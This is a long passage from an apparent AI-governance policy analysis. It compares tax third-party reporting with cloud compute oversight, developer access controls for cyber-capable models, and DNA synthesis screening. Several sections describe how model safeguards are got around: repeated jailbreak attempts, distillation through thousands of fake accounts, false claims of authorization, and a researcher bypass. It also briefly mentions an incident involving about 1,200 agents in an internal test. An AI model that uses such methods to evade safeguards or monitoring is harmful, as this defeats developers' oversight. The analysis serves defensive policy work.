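Suppose a Chilean timber merchant sells wood for $1,000 to a carpenter, who turns it into a table and sells it to a family for $1,500. At Chile's 19 percent value-added tax rate, the merchant owes $190. The carpenter owes $285 minus that $190, or $95. If the merchant hides the sale and gives no receipt, the carpenter loses the $190 deduction, so the carpenter will insist on a receipt. The family can't deduct anything, so it has no reason to ask for one.

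Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested this reasoning in two experiments covering more than 445,000 Chilean companies. In the first, the tax authority wrote to over 100,000 randomly chosen companies and told them that an audit had become more likely. VAT payments rose at once, but much less on sales to other companies than on sales to consumers.

Pomeranz argues that the weaker response is evidence for paper trails, because companies that were already declaring most of their sales to other businesses had little left to correct. The same difference appeared between the two kinds of sales within a single company. The same owners were more honest about sales that left a record elsewhere, which helps answer the skeptic's objection to the Danish results.

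In the second experiment, the authority chose companies it suspected of evasion and warned a random half of them about a coming audit. The warned companies' suppliers then paid more VAT, but the warned companies' customers did not. This fits the theory, because a company that expects an audit wants receipts for what it bought, and each receipt commits a supplier to declaring the sale.

Most Chilean companies kept these records in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit. The records still discouraged evasion, but among suspected evaders the paper trail had worked poorly until the warning arrived. Official estimates of VAT evasion in Chile have ranged from 12 to 27 percent since 1990, so even a tax built around paper trails can leave substantial evasion.

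### Ecuador's companies and their new costs

The clearest warning comes from Ecuador, where in 2011 and 2012 the tax authority compared companies' declared revenue with information from their customers, credit card companies, customs and banks. It then told almost 8,000 companies that they had declared too little revenue and asked them to correct their returns.

Only 10 to 20 percent of the companies complied with the tax authority's request. Some notices never reached the right person, but Carrillo and colleagues conclude that most companies ignored the request. Legal constraints made it harder for the authority to prosecute them.

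Companies that responded and knew the authority's figure raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But for every extra dollar of revenue that companies declared, they also declared 96 cents more in costs. The tax is on profit, so the government gained very little.

A sample notice lists revenue of $190,500 on the company's return and $255,300 in the tax authority's records, a discrepancy of $64,800. A company that responded in the average way would have declared about $60,000 more revenue and about $58,000 more costs. Companies paid 15 percent of profit to their employees and 25 percent tax on the rest, so it would have owed only about $500 in extra tax, compared with about $12,800 if it had not declared the extra costs.

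Some of the added costs may have been real. Auditors in Ecuador looked for low profit rates, so a company could avoid attention by leaving both revenue and costs off its return. Of all returns, 26 percent listed lower costs than third parties had reported. Still, honest correction probably doesn't explain most of the change. More than half of the notices involved over $50,000, and 28 percent of the notified companies had declared no revenue at all. Companies most often added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to check.

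The authority told only some companies the revenue figure it had calculated. Companies that knew the figure often reported exactly that amount, while the others raised their reported revenue by 36 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. The two groups received notices about different tax years, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that many companies admitted only what they thought the authority already knew.

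Carrillo and colleagues say that research by Joel Slemrod and others on American reports of card payments to small businesses is consistent with this kind of shifting. The problem can therefore arise in rich countries as well as poor ones, wherever outsiders report one part of a calculation and the taxpayer supplies the rest. In a research brief on the Ecuador study, Carrillo and colleagues add that outside reports could become more useful as they cover more transactions and the tax authority gets better at checking the remaining items.

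### When the reporter would rather tell the truth

A third party's report is useful only if the third party doesn't help the taxpayer lie. An employer could pay part of a worker's wages in cash, report only the rest and split the saved tax with the worker. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) propose a reason why large companies rarely manage this. According to a summary by the economics website VoxDev, they argue that employees and business partners see the company's records, and that collusion gets harder to sustain as more of them know about it.

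The risk that a false report will be exposed can grow quickly with the number of people who know about it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 95 percent with five people but only 37 percent with 100. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large company's payroll records can be trustworthy even if no employee is unusually honest.

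Pomeranz's results are consistent with this theory, since small companies reacted more strongly to the audit letters. But small companies also sell more often to consumers, which may account for much of the difference.

The general condition is that a reporter will be honest if:

gain from a false report < chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose a cloud provider earns a 20 percent profit on a $390 million training contract, and the customer will leave unless the provider hides the training run. The provider would gain $78 million by lying. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, lying is unprofitable on average only if exposure would cost the provider more than $156 million. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for developers in California, would be far too small. Losing its supply of new American chips might be enough to deter the provider.

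### Applying the lesson to compute

None of these studies examines cloud computing, so some steps in the comparison have published support and others are inference:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Providers count chip-hours in order to bill | Published, by Egan and Heim |
| Outside reports make self-reports more accurate | Measured for taxes in Denmark, the United States and Chile |
| People shift misreporting to items that outsiders don't record | Measured for taxes in Ecuador |
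| A provider's invoices are more reliable than its reports to the government | Inference |
| Developers would misstate what they used the compute for | Inference |
| Providers that invest in developers have more reason to protect them | Expected by Heim and colleagues, but not measured |

Cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing, and those records are the closest equivalent to an employer's payroll. The provider wants to bill for more hours and the customer wants to pay for fewer, so an invoice that both accept is probably close to accurate, like a VAT receipt.

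But the provider's report to the government is a separate document. The provider could charge for 69 million chip-hours, collect the full price and report only 20 million to please a customer who wanted to stay below a threshold. An accurate invoice makes the report more reliable only if the report has to match it. Regulators should therefore ask for the billing records themselves and compare some of them with bank payments.

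Employees are also less likely to expose a cloud provider's false report than a false payroll report. A worker knows her own pay and can see whether her employer reported it correctly, but a data center engineer may know that a customer uses 100,000 chips without knowing what her company told the government. In addition to the whistleblower protection that Heim and colleagues propose, a rule could make exposure more likely by requiring providers to show their reports to the staff who manage large accounts.

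Ecuador suggests what developers would do if providers reported honestly. The two calculations have the same form:

taxable profit = revenue − costs

compute used to train one model = total compute − compute used for other work

In both cases, an outsider reports the total and the regulated company reports how much to subtract. At the speed used earlier, 69 million chip-hours equal about 10^26 FLOP. If a developer used all of them to train one model but claimed that half went to experiments and answering users' questions, its declared training run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The claim would be believable, given Egan and Heim's estimate of how much compute goes to experiments and repeated attempts.

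A government could prevent this by setting the threshold on total compute and allowing no deductions. Like taxing revenue instead of profit, this has a drawback, because it would treat a company running hundreds of small jobs the same as one training a single large model. That is a minor problem if the rule only requires large customers to identify themselves, but a serious one if it imposes expensive safety tests on the developer. In the second case, the regulator would need evidence about any deductions it allowed, and the provider's records of power use and network traffic could supply some of it.

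The regulator should also ask for the developer's figure before revealing the provider's. If the developer already knows that the provider reported 69 million chip-hours, it can fit its explanation to that number. Otherwise it has to guess, and a wrong guess would give the regulator a reason to look more closely.

Developers could also move work to places that no provider reports, such as their own chips or a foreign cloud outside the rules. Ecuador's tax authority faced a similar gap. It used a company's tax number to add up what every customer had reported about the company, and treated the total as the least the company could have earned. A regulator could likewise add up a developer's chip-hours across providers. This would expose a developer that split its work among several clouds under its own name, but not one that used front companies.

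### Where the comparison is weakest

A cloud provider that owns part of a developer can gain from filing a false report about it, even if the developer pays nothing for the favor. If the provider owns 20 percent of the developer, and a false report spares the developer a 60-day delay that would cost $260 million, the provider's share of the saving is $52 million. Investigators often discover collusion by finding a payment, but this kind of collusion wouldn't require one.

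The provider's stake in the developer gives it less reason to falsify invoices than separate reports. If the provider left $1 million off the bill, it would recover at most $200,000 through its 20 percent share and lose the rest. This is another reason to rely on billing records rather than separate reports, though the argument weakens as the stake grows. When the provider is also the developer, it reports on itself, as a sole proprietor does, although a company with thousands of employees runs a greater risk that one of them will expose a false report.

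Another weakness is that no government has audit data on AI developers. Economists know that third-party reporting works for taxes because auditors examined thousands of returns, including many that looked normal. Without similar checks, a regulator that received matching figures from a developer and its provider couldn't tell whether both were honest or both were lying, or estimate how often either happens.

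The IRS has faced a smaller version of this problem with digital assets. It says auditors need time to learn how to find evasion in a new area and to complete enough examinations to measure it. It also warns that a small sample of very rich taxpayers may miss the few who hide the most.

That second warning applies strongly to AI because there are few large customers. Suppose 600 customers worldwide each rent enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and six of them are hiding such a run. A regulator that audited 60 customers at random would find at least one of the six slightly less than half the time, even if its auditors never missed anything. Otherwise, it would find nothing and might conclude that everyone was following the rules.

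A low average evasion rate is also less reassuring for AI than for taxes. If a tax office collects what is due on 99.7 percent of reported income, the missing 0.3 percent has little effect on the budget. A government looking for dangerous models could see 99.7 percent of all compute and still miss the one training run that was dangerous. At first, it would do better to audit every customer above the threshold than to rely on a sample. There would be at most a few hundred such customers, so this would take far fewer audits than the Danish experiment, although each one would be much harder.

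## Controlling access to finished models

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers handles every request to the model, so it can turn away some users and refuse some questions. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened these controls in 2026, largely because their newest models had become good at breaking into computer systems.

### Verifying accounts and organizations

The simplest limit is geographic. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API and may block accounts used from anywhere else. In April 2025 it also began verifying organizations seeking its advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organization had to provide a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organization in 90 days. OpenAI may now also compare an applicant's documents with official business or tax records and screen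 the applicant for risk.

These checks resemble the ones Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers, but they cover far more people. Ansari points out that training customers are large, identifiable companies that run long jobs, while API customers send huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. By the earlier estimate, at most about 600 customers worldwide could each rent 32,000 chips at once. OpenAI serves around a billion users and can't trace the owners behind every account. Developers therefore check most users lightly and ask those who want riskier functions for more evidence.

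### One model with two levels of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organizations can use Claude Mythos 5.1 directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. When someone sends Fable 5.1 a request, Anthropic screens it for dangerous cyber uses in two stages:

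1. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity and picks out traffic that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model examines that traffic and, together with the probe's result, determines whether to block it.

A blocked request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The screening triggered so consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking skill that Fable 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.8. The public version will look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps the people who maintain the code, but it won't write programs that exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the previous version, Fable 5, also sent Opus 4.8 certain requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model.

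Security professionals who need more can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
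| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

Individuals show a photo ID, and organizations add their business registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation. A company's own team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic has required approved organizations to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key can be used.

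The program also restricts resale, which is a serious problem for cloud providers. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and the clients may not send requests to the model themselves. OpenAI similarly forbids members of Daybreak, its program for security professionals, from passing their access to third parties.

Daybreak, OpenAI's security access program, has had two tiers since August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds more advanced and offensive tasks. Both tiers require identity verification, continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

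OpenAI used the same program to release GPT-6 Astra in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to Daybreak Blue.

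### What a developer sees that a cloud provider can't

Suppose two customers ask a model to break into a hospital's network. One works for the hospital's security team and the other wants to extort money from the hospital. If both run the model on rented chips, the cloud provider sees similar chip-hours and network traffic. If they use a developer's API, the developer sees the requests, and an approved testing team will already have shown who it is and what work it does. The developer can answer the first customer and refuse the second without affecting anyone else. It can also treat some accounts more strictly, as OpenAI does by refusing a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

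The developer still has to take some of the customer's explanation on trust. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. An attacker who obtained an approved account might therefore get the model's help by falsely claiming to be authorized. The checks on the applicant's identity and work are important because they don't depend on the model's judgment.

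Reading requests also intrudes on privacy more than counting chip-hours does. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the successor to Mythos 5.1, says customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Many businesses don't want that, so Anthropic is developing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated monitoring would continue, but the customer would by default carry out any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This would protect trade secrets, but it is a form of self-reporting, since a company could be investigating its own employees and deciding what to tell Anthropic.

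Judged by the criteria used for compute, access control does well on excludability as long as the weights stay private. It does badly on quantifiability, because there is no standard unit for how dangerous a request is, and on timing, because it can't prevent anyone from training a model.

Controlling access to finished models also doesn't necessarily cover what developers do with their own models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, but the agents in the internal test weren't subject to them. OpenAI has since strengthened the monitoring and isolation of its internal work. To make sure that this continues, a regulator would need a rule that applies to developers.

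### How well the safeguards hold

Most of the published evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic's system card describes getting around Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and the company had found no evidence of a bypass method in its most severe category. It also paid two outside organizations to test the safeguards.

OpenAI tested Astra on prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. The model refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

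1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59 percent

For the older model it would be more than 99 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and these figures leave out the separate classifiers that screen requests to the finished product. Monitoring also lowers the odds of success, because an attacker who fails nine times may lose the account before the tenth attempt. Safeguards trained into a downloaded model lack this important advantage, because nobody monitors the failed attempts.

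An attacker can avoid much of this monitoring by spreading requests across many accounts. The best-known use of this tactic is for distillation, or training a new model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic says copiers often work on an industrial scale and use thousands of fake accounts. It has a commercial interest in this claim, and its announcement does not give the number of cases, but the method is plausible. A company that wanted 10 million answers could collect 10,000 through each of 1,000 accounts, and each account would look like an ordinary business customer.

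Identity checks make it harder to copy a model through many accounts. OpenAI's original rule let each ID verify only one organization every 90 days, so verifying 1,000 organizations in that time would take 1,000 IDs. A developer can also look for accounts with similar questions or shared payment details. Anthropic has changed its API to block one widely known copying technique. At first the change applied only to new accounts, so copiers with existing accounts could continue for a while.

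Access control is particularly useful against distillation because the copier's training run may be too small for a cloud check to catch. The original model's developer is best placed to notice the copier's many requests and has a strong commercial reason to look for them.

### The export order of June 2026

Access controls can also fail because the developer doesn't know something about its users that the government considers important. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

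The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, and that the method never gave access to Fable 5's most dangerous skills. Anthropic had a commercial interest in giving this account because it wanted its product back on sale, though it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also considered its safeguards extremely strong.

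The episode shows how quickly a government can cut off access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, and that a developer can enforce a rule selectively only if it already has the right information about its users. A cloud provider would have the same difficulty if it had never asked its customers who owned them. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it ask users of its consumer plans for identification, but Techzine reports that the change doesn't apply to business subscriptions.

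### The developer as gatekeeper

Developers also have mixed motives when they decide who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company also chooses which customers are trustworthy enough to buy the most powerful functions. It told Fortune that the first testers of Astra's full cyber capabilities included the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, but it declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well.

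A developer can be too strict as well as too lenient. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At launch, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations, so a hospital in Spain would have had to defend itself without the model, however careful its security team was. A government could reduce both problems by requiring developers to record whom they approve and reject, and by letting an auditor inspect a sample of the decisions.

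Cloud companies could supply some of the outside evidence. Many customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and those who apply for the cyber program through one of these companies have to link their cloud account to the application. The cloud company and the developer then both have records of the same customer, which an auditor could compare for differences in names or addresses. Cloud companies have no such records of customers who buy directly from the developer, unless those customers also rent compute.

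### The limit set by open-weight models

A user rejected by OpenAI or Anthropic can switch to another company's model once that company publishes the weights of one with the same dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues observe that malicious users may turn to open-weight models because they do not have to get around a developer's safeguards. They conclude that model-based rules depend on the strongest closed models staying ahead of open ones.

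The length of that lead determines how long access control remains useful. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that Anthropic tested after the Amazon report, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same demonstration, so the lead was already gone for that task. The lead may be longer for harder tasks, so an average lag on general tests wouldn't show how long a specific dangerous skill stays restricted. It may also be shorter for someone who can afford to let an open-weight model reason for longer.

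A temporary lead can still be valuable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders should get powerful models before attackers can use similar ones on a large scale. A nine-month lead would give software companies that long to find and repair flaws with the restricted model. The argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch human vulnerability to a new pathogen the way they can patch software.

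### An open-weight model on rented chips

Supporters of using both checkpoints can argue that cloud checks control who can build a powerful model, while access controls determine who can use it. This division is hardest to apply when someone downloads a capable open-weight model and runs it on rented chips. The compute provider has no large training run to notice and the developer has no account to close, so the compute provider may be the only company able to restrict how the model is used.

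If the model needs a server with eight chips, renting one costs about $45 an hour, or $7,500 a week, at the 2024 price of $5.60 per chip-hour. The customer is using one four-thousandth of the 32,000 chips in the earlier example and about 1 percent of the number that triggers the November 2026 remote-access rule. If the world has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, up to 2.5 million customers could each rent eight at the same time, too many for any provider to investigate the way it would a frontier developer.

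A larger operation might not stand out either. About 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. If one server could run 50 agents at once (an illustrative figure), 24 servers with 192 chips in total could run that many. The customer would pay about $1,100 an hour and still be far below both thresholds.

How much the provider can do depends on which service it sells:

| How the customer runs the model | Who handles the requests | What the company in between can do |
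|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company's API | The hosting company | Verify the user, screen requests, close the account |
| On rented servers | The customer | Verify the customer, answer complaints, close the account |
| On the customer's own chips | The customer | Nothing, because no company is in between |

A hosting company that offers an open-weight model through an API receives users' requests, much as OpenAI or Anthropic does, so it could screen them with its own classifier. Ansari notes that such controls, which the platform runs outside the model, can still work after someone has retrained the model to remove its refusals. A government could therefore apply the same access rules to everyone who offers a highly capable model as a service, whoever trained it.

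A customer who wants to avoid these rules can rent bare servers instead. The provider then normally cannot see the requests, and requiring it to inspect them would raise the problems of encryption and constitutional law discussed earlier. But it can still verify customers' names and keep records. If a victim traced an attack to an address at the data center, the provider could identify the account and shut it down within hours. To do this, it would have to check small customers as well as large ones, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in 2024.

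This works only for misuse that can be traced to the server. Someone who used the model to plan a biological attack might never connect the model to anyone else's computer, and no victim could complain until the attack had happened. Someone who used it to write malicious code could launch the attack from another machine.

The proposed division of labor therefore works for closed models but not for open-weight ones. Checking small cloud customers' identities can help investigators after some kinds of misuse, but it is a poor substitute for a developer that sees every request. Cloud oversight is more useful earlier, while the developer is training the model on thousands of rented chips. A government that learned of the training run at that stage could ask for safety tests before the developer published the weights, but it would need legal power over the developer to delay publication if the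 results were bad.

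## DNA synthesis screening as a working provider-level checkpoint

Someone who uses an AI model to design a dangerous virus still has to turn the design into physical DNA or RNA. Laboratories often order this material from specialized companies, some of which have screened their customers and orders since the late 2000s. Like a cloud provider, a DNA company sells a technical input that most customers use for ordinary work but a few could use to cause great harm. DNA screening is therefore a closer precedent for cloud oversight than the banking rules are.

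### How a company screens an order

DNA synthesis means building DNA chemically from a written sequence of its units, called nucleotides. Researchers use the results to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes screening as a security check on these orders. A careful company works roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends the sequence as text, with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
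2. The company checks that the customer exists and has a plausible reason for the order.
3. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
4. If the software finds a match, an employee investigates, for example by asking for a license or contacting the institution's biosafety officer.
5. The company ships, delays or refuses the order and keeps a record.

A DNA synthesis company needs to check both the sequence and the customer because a sequence from a dangerous virus could be for a vaccine or a weapon. Software can match the sequence to the virus, but only information about the customer can help explain the order. Under the industry's main protocol, companies supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research", according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*.

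### From an industry protocol to federal policy

Concern about mail-order DNA began with two events. Scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

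Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that companies had to demonstrate their screening to join but did not have to pass another test afterwards.

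In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the first federal screening requirement tied to funding. Under its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed OSTP's screening rules. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, OSTP planned a stricter second stage for October 2026, in which companies would screen shorter sequences and check for harmful functions, even in sequences that don't come from a listed organism.

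In May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to extend screening to research without federal funding. An estimated 25 percent of American work on human pathogens falls into that category. OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, companies had to prepare for the second stage without the promised guidance. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance was still missing 11 days before the stage was due to begin.

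The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A research institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

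The new policy still covers only federally funded buyers, despite the order's wider aim. Two bills in Congress would help close that gap, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, expects any law to come in 2027 at the earliest.

Britain has relied on voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a legal requirement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission proposed a legal requirement in December 2025 as part of the European Biotech Act. The requirement would apply to every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue. EU health ministers first debated the act in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta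 and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

### How much of the market screens, and at what cost

When the consortium began, its five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes, according to the trade publication GEN. That figure is old and excludes shorter pieces of DNA, which are a growing part of the market.

Screening looks much less common when measured by number of companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey in which only 69 of more than 700 known providers, less than 10 percent, had screening that outsiders could identify. Other companies may screen without advertising it. The two figures are compatible, because a few large companies can make most of the DNA while hundreds of small ones make the rest. The cloud market is similar, with four hyperscalers and many neoclouds.

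The cost of screening DNA orders depends largely on how many of them an employee has to review. For illustration, if software flagged 1 percent of orders and each review cost $100, reviews would add an average of $1 per order. At 5 percent, they would add $5. This expense is harder to afford for a company that sells short, cheap sequences than for one that sells whole genes.

Delay may matter more than the direct cost of screening. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* observes that companies that screen orders may lose customers who want faster delivery and less scrutiny. Cloud providers could more easily absorb the direct cost of checking their largest customers, since even a $100,000 investigation would cost less than 0.03 percent of the $390 million contract in the earlier example. A rule that covered every small account would put cloud providers in a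 position much closer to that of DNA companies.

In published tests, 36 of 38 DNA providers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, filled an order that better checks would have stopped. Tests also found that screening software missed some hazards. Screening companies released fixes before the researchers published their findings, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated tools still vary in how well they work.

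The provider test was deliberately difficult, so it doesn't measure how often companies catch a simpler order. But it does show that belonging to the consortium doesn't guarantee effective screening, which is unsurprising because members don't have to pass another test after joining. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants 90 percent of providers, or at least 35 in a group of 38, to recognize hazardous sequences in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

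### DNA providers and cloud providers compared

| Feature | DNA synthesis | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | Vaccines, drugs, basic research | Business software, research, AI products |
| Companies between maker and user | More than 700 known providers | About 200 to 900, depending on the definition |
| What the provider can examine | The customer and the exact sequence | The customer, the amount of compute and some patterns of use |
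| Size of a dangerous order | Can be small | Large for a new frontier model, small for running a published one |
| After delivery | The provider can't take the DNA back | The provider can stop the work, but the customer may keep saved weights |
| Resale | The consortium's protocol rules it out | Common |
| Equipment outside the provider's control | Benchtop synthesizers | Privately owned chips |
| Dividing the work | Several companies each see part of an order | Several clouds each see part of a training run |

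The most important difference is that a DNA company has to read a sequence to make it, while a cloud provider doesn't normally see its customers' code or data. Screening therefore adds a step to work the DNA company already does, but a cloud provider has nothing comparable to check against a database.

DNA companies can't always tell which sequences are dangerous. A list of known pathogens works well for catching exact copies but less well for new sequences, so OSTP wanted companies to consider what a sequence does. The 2024 framework still lacked guidance on this as its deadline approached. A regulator that wanted cloud providers to judge whether a model was dangerous would be asking for a kind of judgment that DNA companies find difficult even when they can see the whole product.

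Gene synthesis and cloud computing differ in how they handle resale, and a cloud rule could reduce that difference. Under the consortium's updated protocol, members deliver synthetic genes to validated end users and not to distributors or resellers, according to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*, so the company that checks the customer also supplies it. A complete ban on cloud resale would disrupt the market, but a regulator could ban unapproved resale above a certain number of chips, which would affect few ordinary customers.

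### Machines that customers own

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so no outside company sees the order. This creates the same problem for DNA screening as a privately owned cluster does for cloud oversight. American policy has already gone further with these machines than with AI chips. Under the November 2026 policy, a certified supplier's machine must block any job that an approved screening tool hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

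The rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The government encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it.

The many AI chips already in use would pose the same problem for a usage control. But advanced chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear, so a control on new chips would cover a growing share of the world's computing power within a few years. A laboratory that needs only a little DNA has less reason to replace a machine that still works.

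Usage controls are also easier to design for DNA synthesizers than for chips. A synthesizer needs the sequence in order to make it, so it can first compare that sequence with a list of dangerous ones. A chip performs multiplications that look much the same whether a model is learning to predict the weather or to break into computer networks. Controls on chips would probably have to limit who uses them or how many can work together, and cloud providers can already check both.

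### What screening suggests about voluntary checks

The consortium's history supports starting with voluntary checks. Its members developed a common procedure and gained experience before the government required anything. By 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, according to Mehta and Hopkins, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

This pattern has an economic explanation. A company that skips screening saves money and can attract customers who dislike delays, while everyone benefits from the checks its competitors pay for. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem. Large companies are more likely to join because they have reputations to protect and can spread the cost over many orders, but a malicious customer can go to a company that hasn't joined.

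The same would probably happen if the hyperscalers adopted customer verification voluntarily. They could cover most rented AI compute, but a customer with something to hide would look for a provider outside the agreement. Finding one for a frontier training run would be harder than in the DNA market, because few other providers have enough chips, but a customer who needed only 800 chips would have many more to choose from.

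The 2024 framework and its successor rely on the government's power as a buyer. A similar rule could require publicly funded universities to rent AI compute only from providers that verify their customers. This would give smaller providers a reason to verify customers, and it would need less new legal authority than a rule for the whole market. But it wouldn't bind a secret group that uses its own money. The DNA policy has the same main gap, since NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to adopt the checks.

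### Uneven coverage abroad

DNA screening also varies greatly between countries. China has about 34 percent of the world's providers and no national screening guidance, although some of its largest companies, including BGI, belong to the consortium. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that the providers they used did little or no screening.

The United States can influence foreign DNA companies because it buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to screen to sell there. This estimate is plausible, but it depends on those companies applying the same checks to customers elsewhere, and they could choose to screen only their American orders.

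In cloud computing, the United States has more influence as a seller of chips than as a buyer, and it uses that influence in the November 2026 export rule. This gives it a stronger hold on foreign companies than it has in DNA synthesis, because most AI data centers need American chips more than a DNA provider needs American customers.

Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of DNA providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If there are still about 700 providers, nearly 500 more would have to start screening, and up to 140 could still not do so. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and company disclosures to leave malicious customers unsure which providers might accept an order. That uncertainty is harder to create in cloud computing if a law publishes its threshold, because customers then know exactly how much compute they can rent without a check.

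### Why refused orders need a shared record

DNA companies have traditionally kept separate lists of hazards, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could try several companies until one fails to flag the order. The advantage this gives the customer can be large. If each provider independently catches 90 percent of dangerous orders and the customer tries ten of them, the chance that at least one misses the order is:

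1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

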